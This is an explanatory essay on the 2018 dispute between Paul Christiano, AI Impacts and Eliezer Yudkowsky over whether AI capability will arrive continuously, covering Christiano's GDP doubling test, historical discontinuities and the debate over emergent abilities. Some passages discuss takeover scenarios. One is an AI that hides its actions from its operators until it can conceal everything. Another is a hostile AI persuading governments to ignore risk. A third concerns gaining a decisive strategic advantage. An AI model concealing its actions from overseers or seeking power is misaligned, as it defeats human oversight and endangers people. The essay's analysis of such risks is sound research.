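# The 2018 argument that AI capability would arrive continuously through useful intermediate systems

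## The 2018 dispute over how general AI would arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a human. Researchers who expect it have argued since at least 2008 about how it will arrive. Some expect a single project to make an advance that puts it far ahead of all earlier AI and everybody else. Others expect AI to improve in small steps, with systems somewhat short of AGI changing the world before AGI exists. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published a case for the second view. At the same time AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, published a review of the arguments for a sudden jump and found none of them convincing.

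Definitions of AGI differ a little in strictness. The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) defined AGI as AI at least as capable as a human "across the board", which rules out an unbeatable chess engine that can only play chess. Definitions of *takeoff*, the passage from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world, differ in a more important way. Filan (2021), in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, defined takeoff as the period from when AI is about as good as humans to when it is far more powerful than they are. This common definition leaves out the years just before human-level AI, and the 2018 dispute is mostly about those years.

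### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated how general AI would arrive at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they had shared. MIRI later collected the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sudden takeoff he expected. He thought that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own abilities would quickly carry it far past human intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later history of the dispute, gives his estimate as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

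Yudkowsky's main reason was the *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Humans do the research today, and it does not make their brains much better. An AI that could do AI research could improve its own ability to do it, so each improvement would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky thought such a loop should either die out or accelerate out of control. Gradual growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that.

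In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided takeoffs into fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days, moderate ones lasting months or years, and slow ones lasting decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He expected one project to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others, unless the leading projects had joined forces beforehand. Rivals might trail the leader by years, as countries had with nuclear weapons and rockets, so a takeoff of days or months would be over before they caught up.

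Hanson answered Bostrom in 2014, again on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he doubted there would be a "local" explosion, in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from weaker than a single human with ordinary tools to strong enough to take over the world. He argued that intelligence means being good at many tasks by using many separate modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Software teams already sell their improvements to one another and build on what they buy. To pull ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, even though everyone else would also be using better software to write better software. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would earn nothing from them. Hanson compared the idea to someone in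 the year 1000 hearing that "industry" is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges it alone and waves it about in the city square.

He conceded that a sudden gain was plausible if powerful AI came from emulating human brains in software, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. So he allowed that some technologies are of little use until they are nearly complete, and his reply depends on ordinary AI software not being one of them.

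Parts of Hanson's case look worse in hindsight. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he expected brain emulation to matter far more than it has. Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's detailed claims, and thought the claims that intelligence is messy and has many parts distracted from the strongest part of the argument. But he shared Hanson's expectation that less powerful AI would change the world before the most powerful kind arrived.

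### Two texts in one week

Christiano (2018) set out his version of the argument in *Takeoff speeds*, published on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February. The same day, Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, announced the project's collection of arguments in a short post, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018). She wrote that the debate had been disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind and much of the evidence was in private conversations. She wanted it written down where people could add to it and attack it. She also wrote that Christiano "had basically the same idea at the same time" and linked to his post as a slightly different take.

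Christiano's motive was much like hers. He did not feel he understood the case for a fast takeoff, and he hoped that listing the arguments he knew would prompt its defenders to state better ones.

The two texts are not independent findings, because Grace and Christiano had founded AI Impacts together in 2014, according to the project's own history. AI Impacts also had ties to the other side of the dispute. Its wiki lists MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as the project's home, and MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed both the AI Impacts page and a short companion to Christiano's post. These people had been reading and arguing with one another for years, so their agreement or disagreement carries about as much weight as the reasons they give.

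The texts also differ in purpose. Christiano made a positive case that weaker systems would come first and matter a great deal. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is closer to a catalogue. It reports that technologies rarely jump well above their past trends, then goes through eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception, ranging from the evolution of humans to the record of the game-playing program AlphaZero. For each reason it gives counterarguments and a verdict, and usually says what evidence would change the verdict. None of the reasons persuaded AI Impacts to expect a large jump at more than the usual low rate, though it left the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed. Grace added that she was "probably missing things".

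According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. A comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, gives his 2018 figure as 30% and raises it to 40–50%, using the economic growth test he had proposed in the original post. But nearly all of that probability lay in scenarios close to the line between slow and fast, and his estimate for the most abrupt ones had fallen below 10%. The two camps therefore disagree less than their labels suggest about whether takeoff would be fast or slow, but they still disagree widely about whether the world could change overnight.

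### What "slow" means

Christiano thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, and wrote that using AI to develop better AI would lead to "runaway growth". Readers have often misread his term "slow takeoff" to mean that AI will develop slowly, or that the intelligence explosion won't happen.

That kind of loop doesn't require a jump. Christiano gave an example while debating Yudkowsky in an online chat, which they published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In the example, AI doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. It might double the speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, the remaining doublings would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never adds up to more than twelve. Something would interrupt the series in practice. Progress would still feel fast to people living through it, even though each step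 grows out of the one before.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would last only a few years, and the world would change so quickly that people could easily fail to cope unless they had prepared. On Bostrom's scale, where slow means decades or centuries, a few years counts as moderate. The comparison is rough, since Bostrom measured from the arrival of human-level AI and Christiano was thinking of the time before it. Still, they expected the upheaval to last a roughly similar length of time, but differed over what the world would look like when the most powerful systems appeared. As Christiano described it, a slow takeoff includes a period of 30% annual economic growth, because weaker AI has already sped up the economy, whereas in a fast takeoff growth goes from 3% to 3,000% a year without such a period.

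This is why he could write that slow takeoff means AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". If AGI arrives in 2040 after a slow takeoff in his sense, AI slightly less capable than AGI is already remaking industry and war in 2037, whereas with a fast takeoff 2037 looks fairly ordinary.

Yudkowsky called this phrasing "disingenuous". He argued that it is accurate only if one assumes the same date for AGI under both views, and he saw no reason to assume that. People who expect capability to build up in small steps usually also expect AGI later. They might say 2055, with large effects starting around 2050. Writing in 2021, he argued that they therefore expect AI to transform the world later than he does. He also said the growth figures misrepresented his view. He expected growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth.

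Yudkowsky is right that "sooner" is meaningless without a point of comparison, but his objection doesn't affect Christiano's argument, which is about the order of events. Small steps also seem less closely tied to a late AGI than Yudkowsky suggested. The blogger Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, pointed out that Christiano just happened to hold both views. Raemon weakly expects a "slow" takeoff to take less calendar time, because people would use AI to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sudden takeoff they would hardly do so until near the end.

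The term "slow takeoff" has caused trouble ever since. Raemon worried that policymakers would take it to mean that they had decades. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates speed from continuity, since a takeoff can be very fast and still follow a predictable curve. "Continuous" and "discontinuous" describe what Christiano had in mind more clearly, but Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", arguing that nobody will stick to words with so many syllables.

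### What turns on the answer

The dispute matters most immediately for how much warning people would get. If takeoff is continuous, it becomes obvious that AI is transforming the world while there is still time to respond, even for governments that are slow to start. In the discontinuous case, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the conventional view shortly before transformative AI arrives may still be that it is thirty years away.

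Warning also affects how researchers could make such systems safe. In a continuous takeoff they can try their methods on AI slightly below human level, see which ones fail and fix them, whereas in a discontinuous one the methods have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they could study beforehand. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected a slower takeoff to lead to far more high-quality safety work, and to let researchers do more of it in sequence, with each piece building on the last. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further, arguing that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it may be worth reaching AGI earlier if that makes the takeoff more gradual.

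The dispute also concerned who would end up in control. AI Impacts noted that both a decisive strategic advantage and a single all-important moment of deployment arguably require a large discontinuity. Grace thought somebody could take over the world without one, but that it was less likely. Christiano remarked that a system well short of AGI would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if it appeared in the world of 2018, but would be worth much less in a world where everybody already had something similar. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise expected a slow takeoff to leave many competing powers in place, and were not sure whether that would be good overall.

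A continuous takeoff would still carry risks. With many competing systems, some are likely to be badly designed or hostile, and the well-designed ones must be able to compete with them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* warns that when a danger grows gradually, researchers may take each small step without much thought, whereas people tend to stop and check before a clear threshold, such as switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb. Christiano agreed that neither case is strictly easier, because some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. The more continuous a takeoff one expects, the more sense it makes to build up the ability to steer governments and companies, rather than insist on settling every technical detail beforehand.

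Christiano's argument rests on separate claims, and a critic can accept that weaker systems will come first while denying that they will do much. Yudkowsky also objected to the starting point. In his view, Christiano treats smooth progress as the default in *Takeoff speeds* and finds each argument for a jump too weak to overturn it, but someone who started from jumps could find the arguments for smoothness just as weak. A reader choosing between the two sides therefore has to test each premise, including the assumption that smooth progress is the default.

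## Writing the argument out as testable premises

Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* fits into three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent one.
2. The slightly less intelligent AI would also transform the world. Growth would be almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as with the incredibly intelligent one.
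3. So incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Yudkowsky opens his exchange with Christiano by going through the post passage by passage, and he mainly disputes the claim that slightly weaker AI would have nearly the same effect. The conclusion also depends on two premises that the steps leave out. The weaker AI has to come early enough for the world to change before the stronger AI arrives, and people have to use it. Yudkowsky illustrates the timing problem with the first nuclear reactor. A reactor just short of sustaining a chain reaction existed only about an hour before one that could sustain it.

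Christiano put a rough number on the gap in the same exchange. He expected that once AI's output in some field matched that of humans, AI would take about a year to become twice as impactful, because he saw no reason for progress to be much faster at that point than it already was. If he's right, the best system of a year earlier would have had half the effect and the best system of two years earlier a quarter, and people would notice effects that large. If the effect doubled every two weeks instead, the system of a year earlier would have had less than a sixty-millionth of it. Both curves are smooth, so Christiano's conclusion also depends on growth being fairly slow around the human level.

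### Why weaker AI would be useful

Christiano expected weaker AI to have large effects because its developers would be trying to make it useful. He contrasted this with a picture in which early AI is like a person with a handicap that shrinks over time. In that picture, a fast takeoff begins when AI crosses a *universality threshold*, beyond which it can keep learning by itself to any level of ability.

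He thought this picture ignored the choices developers make. At any given time they can build systems that are more general but slow and expensive, or systems that are fast and cheap but narrow. If generality is very valuable, they will build general systems early, while those systems are still slow and expensive. These systems would then get better as the technology improved. As long as the best available combinations of generality, speed and cost improve gradually, so does the usefulness of the best system anyone can build.

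He also believed that researchers in 2018 could already have built universal AI, and hadn't because it would have been extremely slow, but he didn't rely on this belief in his argument. The AISafety.com reading group, whose notes appear in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, thought most AI researchers would disagree with him. The group also pointed out that developers can't give up speed to get universality if they don't know how to build a universal system. The argument does seem to me to require that knowledge.

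Yudkowsky found it very plausible that generality would first appear in a crude form, but he didn't see how this helped. A lab could give an exciting crude system a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano's reasoning about trade-offs doesn't guarantee that the result would take years to become dangerous.

### The doubling test

Christiano proposed a test for whether weaker AI had transformed the world first. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year, and over an eight-year interval before it first doubled in two years.

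If output doubles in *T* years, it grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year on average:

| Doubling time | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, so Christiano was predicting four years of growth at nearly seven times the present rate. Those four years must end before the start of any year in which output doubles. Otherwise almost any economy would meet the condition, because output will normally double over a four-year period that includes a one-year doubling.

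Here are two invented economies, both starting with an output of 100:

| Year | Growth in economy A | Output of A | Growth in economy B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 18% | 144 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 24% | 179 | 5% | 118 |
| 6 | 30% | 233 | 10% | 130 |
| 7 | 50% | 349 | 25% | 162 |
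| 8 | 100% | 698 | 100% | 325 |

Economy A passes, because its output goes from 109 to 233 between years 2 and 6, and it doesn't double in a single year until year 8. Economy B fails, because its output rises by only about half in the four years before its one-year doubling. But a takeoff that fails Christiano's test can still give people some warning. Growth in B had been speeding up for three years before the doubling and had reached 25%, which would be extraordinary for the world economy.

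Christiano's 30% for a fast takeoff was his probability that the test would fail. In a discussion after the 2021 debate, he gave only 10–20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects. The rest of the 30% covers worlds more like economy B.

There may also be precedent for failing the test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* compared the test with estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably hadn't doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution passes the test. Christiano had thought his threshold was beyond any plausible precedent, and conceded that he was wrong. But he was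 sceptical of the ancient figures and expected revisions to make the jumps less abrupt. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures, but they cover one of the few changes in history as large as the one under discussion.

The test separates the two sides fairly well. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as one. However, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls this measure overrated, and *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI advancing steadily for years before it is a large enough part of the economy to show up in GDP.

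### How the AI Impacts review differs

AI Impacts started from technology in general. It looked for *discontinuities*, jumps well above the extrapolated trend of some measure of progress, and sized each one by the number of years of past progress it equals. Chess programs made one of a bit over five years in 2007, for example. Because large ones are rare, AI Impacts wanted a special reason to expect one from AGI, and it had a reply to each of the eleven it considered:

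| Reason to expect a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Humans far outdid other apes after a short stretch of evolution. | Evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. |
| Somewhat bigger brains seem to bring much greater ability, so more hardware might too. | If hardware paid off that well, developers would already be using a great deal of it. |
| AI will improve AI in a feedback loop. | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate. |
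| Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm. | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. |
| Once one AGI exists, copies are cheap. | Copies of the slightly worse software before it were cheap too. |
| Anyone with the computing power to find and train an AGI can run a huge number of them. | They would again be replacing slightly worse software. |
| A new kind of technology may start at a high level, as the first aeroplane started out 40 feet wide. | If the quality mattered, people would already have been pursuing it in other ways, and some broader measure would jump too. |
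| The game-playing program AlphaZero may have been a jump. | One case among many areas of AI wouldn't raise expectations much. |
| An AI that can fully replace a person will be far better than people at some parts of the job. | New technology can usually help people before it replaces them. |
| Steady technical progress can cross a threshold where its value leaps. | Developers will spend more to reach such a threshold, which uses up much of the gain. |
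| Overtaking humans is a threshold of that kind. | Human skill varies widely, and machines overtake people at different tasks at different times. |

AI Impacts didn't claim to have refuted all of these. It had not investigated whether AlphaZero was a jump, for instance. If it found even one substantial jump in recent AI progress on something people had been working on, it would raise its estimate of the chance of jumps around AGI by more than that case would justify on its own. This is because such a jump would suggest that the many people who expect discontinuities are right, even if nobody has written down a good argument for their view.

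Yudkowsky's first comments on Grace's announcement were friendlier than his later reply to Christiano. He said the piece raised the level of debate, but found it hard to tell two kinds of argument apart. One is that we might learn something from past rates of technological progress about how much capability a given amount of research produces, which would be useful evidence about AI. The other is that AGI belongs in a class with other technologies, so anyone who thinks it's different needs a very strong argument. He evidently trusted the second argument less, and the review does rely on it.

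His colleague Nate Soares objected to the word "discontinuity", according to *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*. Soares expected people to build AI in various ways, with some new systems improving far more steeply than existing ones from the moment they start working, as Google's search engine did when it went from not working to working a little. He did not think the main issue was whether a system leaps forward while it learns. Grace replied that by "discontinuity" she usually meant one system doing much better than the system before it. Soares was predicting a discontinuity by that definition, so they disagreed about more than the word.

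Christiano's and AI Impacts' predictions could each be true without the other. AI might improve on trend, as AI Impacts would predict, but so steeply that the world economy doesn't double over four years first. An intelligence explosion could look like this. AI could also make a large jump after weaker systems had already doubled the economy in four years, which would still satisfy Christiano's test. Evidence that technologies rarely jump therefore supports his claim that slightly weaker AI will come first, but it doesn't show how much earlier it will come.

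### Whether weak reasons add up

Rejecting eleven reasons one at a time is risky if only one of them has to be right for a jump to happen. If each had an independent 5% chance of producing a jump, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^11, or about 43%.

The reasons overlap, though. AI Impacts judged the arguments from human evolution and from brain size together, and treated overtaking humans as a special case of a value threshold. It also thought cheap copying, including the version about computing power for training, could only amplify a jump that had some other cause. Merging the overlapping reasons and dropping cheap copying leaves seven, and at 5% each, the total chance of a jump falls to 30%. The 5% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Still, someone who finds every reason on the list weak could reasonably consider a jump a serious possibility.

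Christiano considered whether the arguments for a fast takeoff might be convincing in aggregate and decided they weren't, because he thought each was perfectly consistent with continuous change and so didn't count against it. This reasoning works for facts that are equally likely whether or not AI capability will jump, and so don't change the odds. But a fact can be consistent with continuous change and still be 1.5 times as likely if capability is going to jump, and four independent facts like that would multiply the odds of a jump by about five. Christiano called the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, so he presumably didn't think it was completely neutral.

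The AISafety.com reading group thought that several of the arguments together give someone who already expects a fairly fast takeoff reason to expect a very fast one. The member who wrote the notes called this a personal interpretation and hadn't formalized it.

### Similar technology without similar effects

Yudkowsky's central objection is that an earlier system can have 95% of a later one's technology without having 95%, or even 10%, of its effect. He thought a small difference could become a large one either when technology produces abilities or when those abilities change the world.

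AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, contained only a little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Circumstances can also magnify or shrink the effect of a difference in ability. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait, because its operators would catch it, but one that can hide everything is free to act. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. An AI that can improve itself may soon far surpass one that almost can. Yudkowsky emphasized that he wasn't predicting any of these scenarios. He only needed them to be possible to show that the inference was invalid.

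He also asked where the historical cases were: the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value, the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and the chimpanzees whose spaceships got 10% of the way to the Moon.

I find the business examples less convincing than the others. They compare single competitors in markets where the winner takes most of the value, whereas Christiano was talking about what AI as a whole could do. Yudkowsky conceded something like this later in his reply, when he said that whole industries do sometimes make money before they reach their most important technology. But he is right that we can't infer a system's effect from how many parts it shares with a better one.

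Christiano didn't defend the inference, and told Yudkowsky that he had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. He claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the world-ending system. If that final system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have taken off instead.

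This is a better claim, but it changes what "slightly less intelligent" means. If the phrase describes the technology, a slightly worse AI almost certainly comes first, but its effects could be anything. If it describes the effects, the slightly worse AI has nearly the same effects by definition, and the open question is whether any such AI comes first and by how long. The argument can seem stronger than it is to a reader who accepts the first step in one sense and the second in the other. In Christiano's sense, this is an empirical claim about how technologies improve. He thought the claim had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

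### What evidence would settle it

Each part of the argument is open to a different kind of evidence:

- **Slightly weaker AI comes first, by years.** The history of technology gives a rate of large jumps, and AI performance since 2018 shows whether AI follows it. A single missing insight that suddenly made general AI work would break this claim.
- **Weaker AI has nearly as large an effect.** If partly capable AI is worth little until it is nearly complete, Christiano is wrong here. The rise of humans is the main case on Yudkowsky's side, and it matters whether earlier investment would wear down any threshold in value.
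- **People use it in time.** Long delays between building a system and using it could let a stronger one arrive first.
- **AI speeds up AI research gradually.** Modest gains from AI assistance should show up well before AI can do the research alone.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn parts of the argument into bets. Christiano argued that if a world-ending system could appear without precursors, then products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky disagreed because he expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep most such products off the market. Christiano also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, would earn less than $10 million a year at first and that its income would then double annually. Yudkowsky said his view gave him little reason to be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, which made it hard to agree on terms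 for a bet.

Christiano also suggested betting on whether there would be a year of 10% world economic growth before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky replied that his view didn't rule this out, but that growth clearly caused by widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's prediction coming true. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet on those terms until the world ended.

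## Choosing which measure of progress has to be continuous

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to agree on bets partly because they had not agreed on what quantity to use. In their chat, Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast AI improves from year to year, and Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis on a graph of that would be. The choice of axis matters because the same events can look smooth on one axis and abrupt on another.

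In 1919, for example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted this as more than a century of progress at the old rate. Yet the speed and range of aeroplanes had both improved step by step. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for liners in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early planes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Once planes had that range, sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic record all at once.

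The first intercontinental missiles broke the record again in 1957. A ballistic missile flies most of its course unpowered, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the ocean. Someone who had followed rocket speeds through the 1950s could have predicted the jump.

A small change in the measure can sometimes make a discontinuity disappear. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, this was far faster than the fastest ships, which took over a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Similarly, nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

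The size of a jump also depends on which curve one extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships. But their size had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it nears a fixed date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Christiano expects AI and the economy to accelerate in much this way, so he can call a change continuous even if it would look like a clear break from a straight-line trend.

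### The candidates

*Training loss* is the most precise measure available for language models. Developers train such a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5% for the right token, and a loss of 1.9 to 15%. Loss falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the largest language model before it, and its loss was still close to the trend from smaller models.

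However, nobody pays for a low loss, and it is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether loss curves would look different once a model reached what Yudkowsky calls the core of generality. Yudkowsky didn't commit to an answer, but said it wouldn't much contradict his view if the dangerous technique at first made no big difference on existing tasks, but carried over to some less popular task and improved much faster there. A smooth loss curve therefore can't settle their disagreement.

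*Benchmark scores* are closer to what people care about, since they record whether a system can do a particular thing, but the shape of the curve depends on the scoring. Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and Go, are an example. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of games. If a Go program starts 400 points below the human champion and gains 200 points a year, its rating follows a straight line. Its expected share of wins against the champion follows an S-curve, rising from 9% to 24%, 50%, 76% and 91% over four years. A yes-or-no measure of whether the best player is a machine changes once, in the third year.

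Christiano suggested measuring Go progress by Elo points gained per year or per dollar of research. He expected a smooth result even for AlphaGo, because much of the sudden progress came from a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. That may be right, but if spending rises a hundredfold in a year, progress per dollar can be smooth while progress per year jumps, and professional Go players would still experience a shock.

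*Usefulness per cost* best fits Christiano's argument. He expects it to improve smoothly because developers are trying to improve it, whereas features they aren't trying to improve "change rapidly all the time". It also accounts for AI that is capable but too expensive to use. However, it is hard to measure. Christiano told Yudkowsky that being worth a lot of money was the only general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal, and Yudkowsky pointed out that income can be a poor guide to value. If several companies sell equally good coding assistants, competition may hold their earnings far below what the assistants are worth to programmers. Income also changes when companies release products, and Christiano allowed that the size of the steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about release dates.

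One way to avoid this problem is to measure what AI *could* do rather than what it earns. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them. The full report, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, focuses on this period because its author thought people disagreed more about the time before human-level AI than the time after. The measure excludes delays in adoption. But someone has to judge which tasks AI could readily automate, and those judgements are much less exact than a model's loss or a sales figure.

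The last two candidates are *world output* and the *power to gain a decisive strategic advantage*. World output adds up everything people buy, so nobody can pick a task after the fact to suit their argument. Strategic power matters most to someone who fears a takeover, but it is the hardest to measure because it depends on the capabilities everyone else has.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a system has to get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*^10.

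| Accuracy per step | Success on ten steps | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

A seemingly modest improvement in accuracy per step, from 80% to 95%, raises the success rate on a ten-step task from about 11% to about 60%. The effect is stronger with more steps. On a hundred-step task, a system with 95% accuracy per step succeeds less than 1% of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds about 90% of the time.

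This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did suddenly better. It called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed close to zero over a wide range of sizes, then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. People who expected a discontinuous takeoff saw this as a small version of what they feared.

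Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the sudden gains came from tests with all-or-nothing scoring, such as counting a sum as wrong if a single digit was wrong. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump in arithmetic became a steady improvement. They also ran more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were slightly better than chance. They then produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

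Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, and had observed that loss was improving on some tasks where accuracy was still flat. But partial credit doesn't account for every sudden improvement. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test results against each model's training loss. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scores.

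A sudden rise on a benchmark is no longer good evidence by itself of a sudden change inside the model, but some thresholds remain after researchers change the scoring. Smooth gains in accuracy per step also don't help someone who needs the whole task done, because a customer gets nothing from a bank transfer with nine of ten steps correct. If most valuable work is like that, usefulness can rise steeply while accuracy per step rises slowly, and the all-or-nothing score describes what the customer experiences. Besides smooth gains in accuracy, Christiano's claim then requires enough tasks of different lengths, or enough ways for people to check and repair the work, to spread the gains in usefulness over years.

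### Which kinds of metric jump

The history of technology offers some evidence about which measures are likely to jump. Grace sorted the 38 trends that AI Impacts had examined and found that product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend. The other 22 metrics, such as the number of books produced and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts, averaged 0.7. Large discontinuities, equal to a century or more of progress, averaged 2 per trend for product features and 0.3 for the other metrics.

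A single feature is only part of what makes a product useful, so a designer can push it to an extreme by sacrificing other features. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts knew of was about one mile. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hardly hit anything smaller than a city. Perhaps armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. This fits Christiano's expectation that jumps are common in things nobody is trying hard to improve.

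For AI, the comparison suggests that a record on a single benchmark, or in the number of parameters, should surprise us less than a jump in overall usefulness. But the comparison is rough. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and many of the discontinuities in these averages broke from trends too unclear to make the jump remarkable. Product trends were less than twice as likely as technical ones to have any discontinuity. Most of the difference in the averages came from trends that jumped repeatedly, especially in the size of large objects, and a few ambitious shipbuilders may account for a good part of it.

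### The case against GDP

Christiano's doubling test uses world output, and critics have attacked that choice for several reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made the fullest case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that people should try to forecast the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expected one set of AI abilities to speed up the economy and another to bring about the point of no return, each after its own delay. He saw no reason why the two should happen at the same time, and thought the point of no return would probably come first.

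He gave several ways this could happen. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than the many workers it would replace, but an AI that advises a political faction behind the scenes could be worth using even if it cost a million dollars a day. Taking power can also be faster than building factories, which takes years. Cortés conquered Mexico in two. A hostile AI might at first need only to persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people who were worried about it. Rival superpowers could also keep their best AI secret, so that little of it would reach the market.

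Growth can also lag for a more ordinary reason. A commenter under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require so much costly reorganization that they may at first reduce output.

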